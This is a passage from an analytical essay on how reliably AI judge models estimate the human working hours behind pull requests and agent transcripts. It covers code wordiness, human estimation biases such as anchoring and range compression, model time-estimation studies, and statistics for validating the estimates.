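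These studies identify what makes changes take more effort on average. They are much weaker evidence about any single change, because nobody had recorded the true hours per change to check the results against. They also suggest which information matters for judge models. A pull request's title and description usually show whether it is a bug fix, but a diff shows much less clearly how far the surrounding code has decayed. If the Codex code base has become harder to change since 2025, a judge that misses this will underestimate the effort of later work, and the growth in estimated hours will be too small.

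In Graves and Mockus's method, the estimates for a developer's changes must also add up to the time the developer worked, so they can't all be three times too high. A judge model's estimates have no such constraint when it scores pull requests one at a time.

Effort is harder to estimate in open-source projects, since many contributors are volunteers and nobody knows how many hours they work. In *Development Effort Estimation in Free/Open Source Software from Activity in Version Control* (2022), Gregorio Robles and colleagues surveyed developers in six large projects about whether they worked on the project full-time, and received more than 1,000 replies. They then looked for the number of commits that best separated full-time developers from the rest. Each developer above that threshold counts as one full-time person, and each developer below it counts as a fraction of one.

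This gives a reasonable total for a project but little information about individual changes. It also depends on a commit representing about as much work as it did when the developers answered, which is no longer safe to assume. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that GitHub recorded about one billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. A part-time volunteer with a coding agent could now easily pass a commit threshold that used to indicate a full-time job.

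### The line counts that AI companies publish

Merged code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024. Its eightfold rise began in 2025, when Claude could run code itself, and steepened in 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the lines the company merged. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality.

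In November, OpenAI reported a roughly sevenfold rise in the lines of code its researchers changed. Anthropic's figure is similar, so neither is likely to be a quirk of one company's records. But both figures count lines, so both would be inflated if AI writes more lines for the same job. In September, OpenAI had said that data on code volume are easy to gather but hard to interpret, because the relationship between code volume and research progress is uncertain. METR (2026) made much the same point about Anthropic's figure.

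*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) discusses estimates by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang of AI's effect on successive stages of software production. In those estimates, AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of releases, the finished versions that projects publish. Some of that difference could come from delays in review and testing, or from larger releases, so it doesn't directly measure how wordy the code is.

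The best direct evidence on wordiness comes from METR's trial in early 2025, which randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Kwa compared completed pull requests from the ten developers who had some with AI allowed and some without. Developers added an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). Because the assignment was random, a difference in the tasks themselves is an unlikely explanation. Some of the extra lines may have been additional tests, or features that the developer would not have bothered to write by hand, rather than padding.

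The central estimate, combined with the 19% slowdown in the same trial, implies that developers with AI produced about 1.5 times as many lines per hour (1.83 / 1.19), even though they took longer to finish their tasks. The comparison is rough because the line counts cover only some of the developers. A manager who judged by lines per hour would have wrongly concluded that AI was speeding the team up by about half.

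If the same factor of 1.83 applied to Anthropic, its eightfold increase would shrink to about 4.4-fold. Kwa calls this central estimate "sketchy" because the interval is wide and the models in the trial are now very old. But he doubts that wordiness inflates Anthropic's figure by much more than a factor of two, because of when the increase happened. Code per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code in the first of those quarters, so the switch from human to AI authors can't explain much of the later rise. Wordiness could explain it only if the newer models were much wordier than the ones just before them, and Kwa says they aren't.

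This is a good argument against a very large correction, but its last step relies on anecdote. Kwa also points out that it could fail if AI makes coding fast enough, because engineers might stop reading most of the code and nobody would notice that it had become bloated. Anthropic could check for bloat by giving its older and newer models the same past tasks and comparing the length of the solutions that pass the tests.

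### Does a judge model escape the problem?

Both METR and Epoch AI tell their judges not to estimate effort from the amount of code alone. But when Epoch AI shows its judges only a sample of a large change, the number of lines in each file is some of the best information they have about the rest.

METR has a little evidence on whether the instructions work. For one staff member, it compared the lines committed each day in January 2026 with the judge's total estimate for that day. Lines committed explained about 46% of the variation in the estimates, a correlation of about 0.68. Adding the number of issues the person had dealt with explained only about 1.4% more.

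Even a perfect judge's estimates would correlate with lines of code, because someone who works a long day usually both accomplishes more and commits more code. The figure therefore doesn't show that about half of the judge's estimate comes from counting lines. The other 54% doesn't show that the judge was responding to difficulty, either. METR notes that some code never gets committed and that commits can land on a different day from the work. Even a judge that only counted the lines in each transcript would therefore not match the committed lines exactly.

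The 46% also comes from only about 20 working days, so an ordinary confidence interval for it runs from roughly 11% to 74%. The figure applies only to METR's judge. Epoch AI's judges don't see transcripts, so they could depend more heavily on the size of a change.

The figure shows that the estimates are related to what the person produced, and that they probably aren't a simple multiple of committed lines. Researchers could use changes with recorded time to check whether the judge's errors grow with size. Suppose a 50-line change and a 500-line change both took four hours by hand. If the judge estimates three hours for the first and nine for the second, and the pattern holds across many such pairs, its estimates depend too much on size.

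An experiment would be more direct, and it wouldn't need any recorded time. Researchers could take a few hundred merged changes and create several versions of each that behave identically and pass the same tests:

- a padded version, with needless wrapper functions, repeated code and long comments;
- a compressed version, with the repetition and unneeded layers removed;
- a mechanically rewritten version, in which a tool has renamed variables across many files or reformatted the code.

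The judge would estimate the effort for each version without access to the others, and every version would have the same title and description. Repeated estimates of the unaltered change would show how much the answers vary by chance. Neither METR nor Epoch AI reports having run such a test.

The result could be a single exponent, e, where estimate ∝ lines^e. If doubling the lines leaves the estimate unchanged, e is 0. If it raises the estimate by 41%, e is 0.5. If it doubles the estimate, e is 1, and the judge handles extra length no better than a line count does. The exponent would then give the effect of wordiness on the totals. With e at 0.5, code that is 1.83 times as long for the same job would raise the estimates by a factor of 1.83^0.5, or about 1.35. A day's total of 18 estimated hours would rise to just over 24, enough to cross Epoch AI's threshold with no increase in useful work.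 If e were only 0.1, the same wordiness would add about 6%.

A judge could pass this test by ignoring the code and estimating two hours for every change. The researchers would therefore also need pairs of changes of similar length where one is known to be much harder, to check that the judge gives the harder one a higher estimate.

The correct estimate also depends on what the prompt asks. Epoch AI asks how long an engineer would need to reproduce "the exact code change that was merged". Padded code takes longer to type out by hand, so an accurate answer should rise somewhat with padding. METR asks about equivalent output, which leaves more room to imagine an engineer writing something shorter. If coding agents add 200 lines of tests that no engineer would have written by hand, Epoch AI's judges are right to count the hours for them, and a better judge would count them more accurately. To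 exclude those hours, the prompt would have to ask how long an engineer would take to deliver the same behaviour in whatever way they preferred. Running that prompt and Epoch AI's on the same pull requests would show how much of the estimated time depends on the way AI wrote the code.

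## Biases in judging effort, in people and in models

Researchers have long studied how people misjudge working time. A judge model may repeat people's mistakes, since it presumably learned about working time mostly from human writing. But most of this research concerns forecasts made before the work starts, whereas a judge model estimates the effort behind a change that already exists. Some human biases should carry over to that task, while others should weaken or even reverse.

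### Optimism and overruns

Software projects usually take more work than planned. Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys, first published between 1984 and 2002, in *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*. Most projects (60% to 80%) ran over budget or schedule, and the average overrun was probably 30% to 40%. A much-cited figure of 89% comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy that refused to tell them how it had chosen its projects. None of the other surveys used a random sample, and most relied on postal questionnaires answered by managers. But *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2014) also put the average overrun at around 30%, and found little sign that accuracy had improved since the 1980s.

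Optimism is only part of the explanation. Requirements often change after the estimate, and companies that underestimate are more likely to win the contract, so low estimates are overrepresented among the projects that go ahead. A judge model largely avoids both problems, because the change it assesses is already finished and nobody is bidding for the work.

The planning fallacy, which Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied in 1994, is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik summarise that research as finding that the fallacy arises because people are more optimistic when they imagine each step of a task going well than when they look back at how long similar tasks took. Careful planning can therefore make an estimate worse.

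Epoch AI's prompt has the judge first describe the steps an engineer would take, then estimate the total effort, as if planning work that hasn't been done. If this affects models as it does people, the estimates would be too low. Researchers could check by having the judge compare the change with similar changes instead and seeing whether the estimates rise.

Models, by contrast, tend to overestimate how long their own work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three coding agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed the agents on the same tasks in separate runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overestimated the time for 83% of tasks, its GPT-6 Astra for 66% and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 for 63%. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) reports that median forecasts from GPT-5 and other models were four to six times too long. These models predicted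 tens of seconds or minutes for tasks they finished in a few seconds.

The models seem to estimate how long a person would take. Those estimates are wrong for a fast machine but might be about right for an engineer, so this result doesn't show that a judge overestimates human hours.

### Looking back at a finished change

When a judge sees the finished change, it has information that an engineer forecasting the same work would lack, such as which design worked, which files needed editing and how long the fix was. This information should make the judge's estimate more accurate, but it can also make the work look easier than it was. People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias.

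Judges can easily underestimate the time people spend on dead ends, such as discarded designs and failed experiments. This pushes estimates down, probably most for debugging and research, where people spend much of their time on things that don't work. A judge might allow two hours for finding and fixing a faulty database query, for example, which would be far too low if the engineer had first spent five hours ruling out the network and the cache. A transcript is of limited help because it records the agent's dead ends, not the ones an engineer without AI would have run into.

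Other assumptions push estimates up. A judge that assumes the work succeeded credits hours for broken changes, such as those that engineers later revert. It may also estimate the time for a generic engineer instead of the specialist who did the work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) says that the human times in METR's benchmark data are for people who know the field but not the particular task. A judge that assumed this kind of expert would overestimate the time for someone who wrote the surrounding code last week.

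Epoch AI and METR both tell their judges to assume the engineer is familiar with the code, but the estimates may not adjust enough. Researchers could test this by having the judge estimate the same pull requests again with the engineer described as a newcomer. METR's outside contractors took many times as long as maintainers, so if the estimates rose by only 30%, the instruction would be having little effect.

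People also misjudge how long past tasks took. In 2005, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed that this is why people underestimate how long future tasks will take. *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2007) tested this idea in two experiments. Estimates of past and future durations showed similar bias, and experience with the task and delay before the estimate affected both in the same way. People did not underestimate tasks that were new to them, which fits this explanation because they had no biased memory of the task to rely on.

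An engineer's recollection that a feature "took about a day" may be biased, and a model that learned from many such recollections could share the bias. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld told students how long an earlier, similar task had actually taken, and the students' predictions improved. A company could try to reduce its judge's bias in the same way, by giving it recorded times for past changes in the same repository. But the students' tasks were counting paper and writing an essay, so it is unclear how much this would help with software.

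Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked agents, after they finished a task, how long the run had taken. With the ordinary records in view, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, the factor rose to 5.38 for Sol and to about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Short exam questions caused much of the error, and excluding them lowered the factors to 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

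Much of the agents' apparent sense of elapsed time therefore came from reading clocks. A judge that reads a diff has no clock and lacks most of the record of how the work unfolded. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent's running time depends on things like server speed that don't affect how long a person takes.

In an earlier study of 200 runs with each of two agent programs, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that a count of visible events in the transcript tracked running time at least as well as the agents' own reports. In Claude Code, the log correlations were 0.91 for the count and 0.86 for the reports. In Codex, they were 0.52 and 0.48. The reports may reflect more than the length of the transcript, but these correlations don't show that they do. Researchers who use a judge on transcripts should compare its estimates with such a count, just as they should compare a judge's estimates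 from diffs with a line count.

### Anchors and misleading details

When people estimate something difficult, a number they have just seen tends to pull their answer towards it, an effect called anchoring. Aranda (2005), in *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation*, gave 23 people the same description of a planned system for foreign trade statistics and asked how many months it would take to deliver. Most were graduate students in computer science, and the rest were professionals. The documents they read quoted a manager who admitted having no experience with such estimates. The manager guessed 2 months in one version, guessed 20 months in another, and made no guess in the third.

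The average estimates were 6.8 months with the low guess, 17.4 with the high guess and 8.3 with none. The high guess roughly doubled the estimate, even though it came from someone who claimed no expertise. The small difference between the low guess and no guess could easily be chance, because those groups had only nine and six people. Participants who had estimated real projects followed the same pattern. Stating a range didn't remove the effect either, since the high group's lower bounds averaged 12.8 months and the low group's upper bounds averaged 8.7.

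Warnings may not help much. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) cites earlier studies in which numbers influenced professionals despite explicit requests to ignore them.

The material that judge models read often contains remarks about effort that could anchor their estimates. An engineer may call a pull request a "quick fix" or mention that it took two weeks, and Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found remarks like "this should take about ten minutes" in agents' transcripts. A remark about the agent's own time is especially misleading, because ten minutes for an agent could be a day's work for a person. If the judge anchors on it, its estimate of the human effort will be too low.

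Prompts can contain anchors as well, sometimes on purpose. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro how long experts would need for various tasks, and gave them reference points, called "calibration anchors", across the expected range. Such reference points could correct a judge that generally estimates too high or too low, or create that bias if they are poorly chosen. Doubling all the reference times and running the judge again would show how much its answers depend on them.

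Researchers could test for anchors in the work itself by repeating Aranda's experiment on a few hundred pull requests. They would make two versions of each, identical except for a sentence in which someone unfamiliar with the code guesses 2 hours in one and 20 hours in the other. The test doesn't require records of how long the work took, because a judge unaffected by anchors should give about the same estimate for both versions.

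Laboratory studies may exaggerate how much such details matter in practice. In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies in Eastern Europe and East Asia to estimate the same five projects. They randomly chose which companies received altered information, such as unrealistic expectations about cost. Completely irrelevant details had some effect, but much less than in the laboratory. Misleading information that was relevant to the work could still change the estimates a lot.

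Misleading labels are probably the greater danger for a judge of code changes. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik describe earlier studies in which professionals' estimates for identical work changed depending on whether it was called a "minor extension", an "extension" or "new functionality". Developers routinely choose labels like these for their pull requests. If AI now writes many of the descriptions and makes the changes sound more substantial than people would, estimated hours could rise without any increase in the work. Giving the judge the same diff once with a plain description and once with an impressive one would measure this effect.

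*Estimation experiments* (2022), a post on the blog Shape of Code, says in its title that the wording of specifications is "mostly irrelevant" in these experiments. The post points out that writing the code is sometimes the least time-consuming part of the job. At a hackathon, the blogger's default estimate for almost any non-trivial requirement is a couple of hours, because they plan to find a suitable library and write some code around it. This fair point identifies a different weakness of judge models. Telling a judge to exclude meetings and review removes some of the variation between workplaces, but the judge still has to guess how thoroughly the engineer would test and document the change.

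### The wording of the request

Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik found that estimates of how long a system will take depend on how the question is asked. They randomly gave 54 employees of a web development company one of two questions about the same small system. One question asked for the total hours. The other asked how much the team could finish in the first week, set at 30 working hours, and then how long the rest would take. The median total was 220 hours for the first question and 85 hours for the second.

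Nobody built the system in this experiment, so the correct figure is unknown. The lower figure was probably too optimistic, since the 46 outsourcing companies had given a median estimate of 190 hours for almost the same specification. In a second experiment with other professionals, the medians were 200 and 120 hours, but the estimates varied so much that this difference could have been due to chance.

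The 30 hours may have acted as an anchor. To explore this, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik had students estimate how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. The median estimate was 270 minutes among students who first said how much the friend could copy in half an hour, and 420 minutes among those who first said how much the friend could copy in two hours.

METR and Epoch AI ask directly how long the work would take, so this effect shouldn't distort their estimates. Asking instead how many changes an engineer could finish in a day would be a mistake, even if it made the results easier to compare with a 24-hour threshold.

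Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested other changes in wording on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 4,100 separate sessions. Replacing "complete" with "finish" shifted the forecasts by 11% for Fable and 7% for Sol. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" shifted them by about 3%. These shifts are small compared with most errors in people's estimates, but 10% is enough to matter when comparing results from two slightly different prompts.

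The estimates depended far more on whose time was being estimated. Fable's estimates for a skilled professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The gap was negligible for short tasks and roughly tenfold for long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, Fable estimated 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes (about two years of full-time work) for a person.

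A judge prompt must therefore state clearly that the imagined engineer has no AI. Epoch AI's list of permitted tools does this well. With a vaguer prompt, a newer judge might estimate the time for an engineer with a coding agent, because more of its training text comes from a time when engineers used them. Its estimates would be too low, and they could fall from one judge model to the next even for the same code.

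### Inconsistency and order effects

People don't reproduce their own estimates very well. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced professionals estimate 60 tasks in three sessions, about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, and the researchers designed the study so that the participants wouldn't notice. For each person's two estimates of a repeated task, they calculated how much higher the larger one was, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differed by 50%.

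The mean difference between the first and second estimates was 71%, the median was 50%, and the correlation was 0.7. One participant estimated 80 hours for a task and later estimated 30. Participants were no more consistent on large tasks than on small ones. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven participants, but each of them gave at least one estimate that was double or half their earlier one.

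Adding up the six tasks reduced the median difference between each person's first and second estimates from 50% for single tasks to 36% for the total. If the tasks had been the same size and the errors independent, the difference should have fallen to roughly 20%. But the tasks varied greatly in size, so one or two large ones largely determined each total.

Judge models appear to be more consistent than the professionals, although the two groups judged different tasks. The models' estimates changed fairly little when Epoch AI let them reason for longer and when Anthropic reworded its prompt. Researchers can reduce any remaining random variation by running the same judge several times and averaging the results.

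Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Grimstad and Jørgensen chose participants with good and bad records in an earlier experiment and found no clear link between accuracy and consistency. The participant with the smallest median inconsistency, 11%, had a median error of 81% in the earlier experiment.

Order can also affect people's estimates. In *Sequence effects in the estimation of software development effort*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik had 362 professionals estimate three large tasks of similar size in random order, and the estimates rose by an average of 10% from the first to the second. A model can avoid this problem by judging each change in a fresh session, as in METR's and Epoch AI's designs. Putting 20 pull requests into one prompt to save money might introduce it.

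### Range compression

People tend to overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones, a pattern known as Vierordt's law after a study from 1868. In estimates of working time, the same pattern is called range compression. The evidence from software is mixed. Two of the surveys in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review found larger overruns on larger projects, which range compression may partly explain, but a third found that small and large projects were equally likely to overrun.

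Some compression is reasonable when information is poor. If a diff says little about how long a change took, the safest guess is close to the typical time for changes in that project. One way to describe such an estimate is:

estimate = typical time^(1 − w) × indicated time^w

The indicated time is the time the evidence alone suggests, and w is the weight the judge gives it. Suppose the typical change takes 2 hours and w is 0.6. If the evidence correctly indicates that a change took 15 minutes, the judge estimates about 34 minutes, and if it correctly indicates 16 hours, the judge estimates about 7 hours. This weighting reduces the average error when the evidence is unreliable, but it makes the largest changes look much smaller than they were. Epoch AI's results depend heavily on those changes, because they account for many of the days above 24 hours.

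The evidence from models depends strongly on the tasks. In an early study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had two agents forecast how long they would take to rebuild various programs from scratch. Both answered about an hour and a half for most programs. On a log scale, the slope of forecast against actual time was 0.24 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A slope of 1 would mean that forecasts rise in proportion to the actual time, and 0 that they don't rise at all. In the later study of 222 tasks, the slopes were 0.89 for both Fable 5.1 and Sol and 1.12 for Astra, so their forecasts rose roughly in proportion to the actual time.

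Newer models may be better at judging effort, but the tasks also changed. The early tasks were all of one kind, while the later ones ranged from exam questions to long research projects, which are much easier to tell apart. Pull requests from a single repository are probably more like the early tasks, so a judge that distinguishes an exam question from a research project very well could still understate the differences in effort between pull requests.

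In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, a small open model, OLMo3-7B, showed the pattern of Vierordt's law. Its forecasts were 1.79 times the actual time on easy tasks and 0.39 times on very hard ones. But the forecasts barely correlated with actual time, and a model that gave every task the same forecast would produce the same pattern. These studies all concern the models' own running time, so they don't show how much models compress estimates of human hours.

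### Where a model's sense of working time comes from

There is a more general reason to expect judge models to underestimate effort. Public text about software contains many estimates, in plans, issue trackers and discussions, but few logs of how long the work took. A model trained on this text would learn more about how long people say tasks will take than about how long they do take. If projects need 30% to 40% more effort than people forecast, a judge that reproduced those forecasts would underestimate the effort by about 23% to 29% (1 − 1/1.3 and 1 − 1/1.4).

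When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked models how long a skilled person would need to rebuild a program, the models sometimes named the person who had originally written it. This suggests that they drew on written accounts of real projects. The models also tend to predict human-like times for their own work, which suggests that they learned about time mainly from text about people.

The argument has several weak points. Public text also contains accounts of how long work took, although people misremember that too. More importantly, "estimate" can mean many things. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) argue in *Software effort estimation terminology* that vague terms make estimates hard to interpret and probably contribute to overruns. One developer gives the shortest time that isn't impossible, another gives the most likely time, and a company gives a price with a safety margin.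 A model that learned from all of these could estimate too high or too low. METR's judge and the first version of Cognition's erred in opposite directions compared with people's own estimates.

Researchers could test the argument on tasks that have both an original forecast and a recorded time. Suppose an engineer forecast six hours and took nine. A judge that sees the finished work but not the forecast might also estimate six. If the judge's errors matched the forecasters' errors across many tasks, that would support the idea that it learned from forecasts. The match wouldn't be proof, because a hidden difficulty could make both estimates too low even if the judge hadn't learned from forecasts.

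Even if the argument is right, a team may be able to correct the problem without retraining the model. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) is about story points, the relative units that many teams use instead of hours. It describes a model's training as a general starting point, which a few examples from a project can help calibrate to that project's scale. For estimates in hours, the examples should include recorded times, because examples with only the team's optimistic forecasts would make the judge's estimates too optimistic as well.

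### What averaging several judges removes

Averaging estimates reduces errors that differ from judge to judge. If one model gives unusually high estimates for changes to user interfaces and another gives unusually low ones, their errors partly cancel. Running several models also reduces random variation between runs, and using several versions of the prompt reduces the effect of any one wording.

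It does much less for errors that the judges share. Suppose each judge's error on a log scale has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of k judges is then:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

If a single judge is typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, averaging three judges reduces the typical error to a factor of about 1.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to about 1.9, and even an unlimited number of judges couldn't get it below about 1.86. These figures are illustrative, because agreement between judges' estimates isn't a measure of how strongly their errors are correlated.

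The judges probably share many of the biases that matter most. They all miss the same hidden effort and see the same impressive description or misleading remark about time. Models trained on similar text may also share a tendency to give estimates that are too optimistic and span too narrow a range.

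## Checking the estimates against recorded working time

The most direct way to test a judge model is to have people do software work without AI, record how long it takes them, and compare the judge's estimates with the records. Both the work and the material given to the judge should resemble what it will assess in practice. Accuracy on short bug fixes is weak evidence of accuracy on week-long features, and a judge that does well with full transcripts may do badly with diffs alone. Several groups have tested judge models since late 2025, but nobody appears to have published a test that meets all these conditions.

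### Ranking, level and spread

Most of the tests report a log correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between the logarithms of the estimates and the logarithms of the recorded times. Taking logarithms keeps a few very long tasks from dominating the result. It also treats errors as ratios, so estimating 8 hours for a 4-hour task is as large an error as estimating 2. The log correlation is 1 whenever the logarithms lie exactly on a rising straight line, which can happen even if every estimate is wrong.

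Suppose four changes took 1, 4, 9 and 16 hours by hand. Judge A estimates three times the recorded time for each. Judge B estimates twice the square root of the recorded hours, which is too long for the shortest change and too short for the two longest. Judge C doesn't read the changes and always answers one hour.

| | Recorded time | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change (hours) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
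| Second change | 4 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Third change | 9 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| Fourth change | 16 | 48 | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 90 | 20 | 4 |
| Log correlation | | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| Mean relative error | | 200% | 46% | 64% |
| Standardised accuracy | | −0.80 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

Judges A and B both have a perfect log correlation. But A's scale error is large, so its total is three times too high, and it puts two changes above 24 hours when neither took that long. B has range compression, and its total is a third too low.

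Researchers therefore have to measure the level separately, for example with the median ratio of estimate to recorded time, which is 3 for judge A. To detect range compression, they also need the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the estimates and recorded times, which is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. Real estimates scatter around the line, so researchers should also report the size of a typical miss, or the share of estimates within a factor of two of the recorded time.

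The log correlation also depends on how much the tasks differ in length. If a judge is typically off by a factor of 2 and task lengths typically differ from the average by a factor of 2, the log correlation is about 0.71. If task lengths typically differ from the average by a factor of 4, the correlation rises to about 0.89, although the judge is no more accurate on any single task. A study that mixes typo fixes with large projects will therefore tend to get a higher correlation than one that uses ordinary pull requests from a single repository.

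### Relative error and naive baselines

For decades, software researchers mostly judged estimates by their mean relative error, the statistic Kemerer used in 1987. It caps the error of an underestimate at 100% but has no cap for overestimates. In the example, judge C's total is 7.5 times too low, yet its mean relative error is much lower than that of judge A, whose estimates are all exactly three times the recorded time.

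Barbara Kitchenham and colleagues showed in 2001 that this statistic mostly describes how widely the ratios of estimate to actual effort are spread, and doesn't really measure accuracy. In 2003, Tron Foss and colleagues tested it on projects they had simulated, so they knew which model was correct. Mean relative error often favoured a worse model, typically one that estimated too low. A team that chose its judge's prompt by minimising relative error could easily end up with a judge that underestimates.

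Even a sound statistic needs something to compare it with. Martin Shepperd and Stephen MacDonell proposed standardised accuracy in 2012:

standardised accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute error of the estimates / mean absolute error of random guessing)

A random guess for one task is the actual time of another task picked at random. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. In the example, random guesses miss by 8.3 hours on average, judge B by 3 hours and judge A by 15, so judge A does worse than guessing despite its perfect log correlation. When Shepperd and MacDonell re-examined published comparisons of estimation methods, they found that the original conclusions were unreliable and that even the strongest results were only moderately better than guessing.

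More recent methods have run into the same problem. Deep-SE, a neural network that estimates story points from the text of a ticket, had seemed clearly better than simple alternatives. In 2022, Vali Tawosi and colleagues repeated the original tests and added about 32,000 more tickets. Deep-SE beat always guessing the median by a statistically significant margin in only 8 of 42 cases. Today's language models contain far more knowledge about software than Deep-SE did, so they may estimate more accurately from the same text. But the main validations of judge models don't report how they compare with a constant guess, even though that comparison is easy to make.

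### What the published tests compared

| Test | Work judged | Estimates compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,000 software tickets | time that developers tracked | 0.46–0.48 |
| METR | 34 agent transcripts | staff members' estimates | 0.83 |
| Cognition | 233 agent sessions | users' estimates | 0.74 |
| *Predicting Expert Evaluations in Software Code Reviews* | 70 commits | ten experts' estimates | 0.82–0.86 |

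The first three figures are log correlations. The only test that used recorded time has by far the lowest correlation, but its judge also had the least information, so the table can't show which difference mattered more.

Anthropic tested the model's estimates on tickets from open-source projects where developers had recorded both an advance estimate and the time they eventually spent. Given only a ticket's title and description, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates that had a log correlation of 0.46 with the time spent. Adding ten example tickets with their tracked times to the prompt raised the correlation to 0.48. The developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67.

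Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse than the developers' is fair if only the order of the tasks matters. Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. But on a log scale, Claude's estimates explain 21% of the variation in recorded time, compared with 45% for the developers' (the squared log correlations). After the best possible correction for level and slope, Claude's typical error on that scale would be only about 11% smaller than the error from giving every ticket the same estimate, while the developers' would be about 26% smaller. The ten examples didn't clearly help, since they lowered Claude's rank correlation to 0.39.

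Claude's estimates also spanned a narrower range than the recorded times and were too high more often than too low. Sonnet 4.5 did better than the older Sonnet 4, so newer models may do better still. A judge that sees the finished change should also be more accurate than one that sees only the ticket.

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on two other sets of tasks, again using descriptions of the work and not the results. One was Cybench, a collection of puzzles from security competitions that records how long the first solver took on each. Both models got the order of the puzzles roughly right but consistently overestimated the times. This is partly expected because the first solver is the fastest of many, while the models estimated the time for a typical expert.

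The second set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, which are closer to the work in a pull request. Annotators had sorted the issues into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. The models' estimates covered too narrow a range and separated the longer bands poorly. The bands are people's judgements, but Anthropic found the same narrow range when it compared estimates with tracked time.

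### Agreement with people's estimates

METR's 34 labels are people's estimates of how long work would have taken without AI, made after an agent had already done it. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and one estimated times for another 8 using only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of 2 to 3 of theirs, and mostly higher.

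METR compares the log correlation of 0.83 with the developers' 0.67 in Anthropic's test, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.67 is how well estimates matched the time spent, while the 0.83 is how well two sets of estimates matched each other. People and models can agree because they misjudge a task in the same way. If the staff's estimates tracked real time about as well as the developers' did, and the judge's estimates held no information about real time beyond what they shared with the staff's, the judge's log correlation with real time would be about 0.83 × 0.67, or 0.56. The actual correlation could be higher or lower, and measuring it would require recorded working time.

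The sample is also small. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.68 to 0.91, and the true uncertainty is larger because a few people supplied all the labels.

Cognition used a larger and more varied sample of 258 sessions from 126 users of its agent. It used 25 sessions to develop the prompt and tested the judge on the other 233. About half of the judge's estimates were within a factor of two of the user's. If the errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, these figures imply that a single well-chosen estimate, applied to every session, would have been within a factor of two about 35% of the time. The judge is therefore clearly better than a constant guess, but by less than the 50% figure alone might suggest.

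Cognition sells the agent whose work the judge assesses, so it benefits if customers trust the estimates. It gathered the data partly through interviews in which users knew they were talking to the company, and it acknowledges that this may have biased their answers. The users who volunteered may also have been unusually keen on the product. Such users might exaggerate how long the work would have taken by hand, and a judge calibrated to their answers would overestimate that time as well.

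Cognition's first version estimated too low by about a factor of two, so the company corrected it with a fitted curve. This couldn't change the log correlation of 0.74, which ignores both scale and slope, but the level of the estimates depends on the correction. If Cognition fitted the curve to the same sessions it used for testing, the estimates would be right on average by construction, and only a fresh sample could show whether the correction holds up.

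Around half of the remaining disagreement came from differences between users rather than between sessions of the same user. Some people consistently gave longer times than others, either because they work more slowly or because they estimate differently. No judge can eliminate this part of the disagreement unless its input identifies the user.

The Stanford study of commits, which used a statistical model as the judge instead of a language model, also relied on people's opinions about effort. BlueOptima's *Review of "Predicting Expert Evaluations of Software Code Reviews"* criticizes the study for this and for not explaining how the researchers chose the 70 commits from 1.73 million. BlueOptima sells a competing measure of coding effort and keeps its core calculations secret, so it isn't neutral. Both objections are still reasonable, and the first applies equally to METR's and Cognition's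 tests.

None of these studies gave a language model a finished diff and compared its estimate with recorded time. Epoch AI's Codex figures depend on judges that read diffs, so the figures still lack a direct check on their accuracy.

### How good the records are

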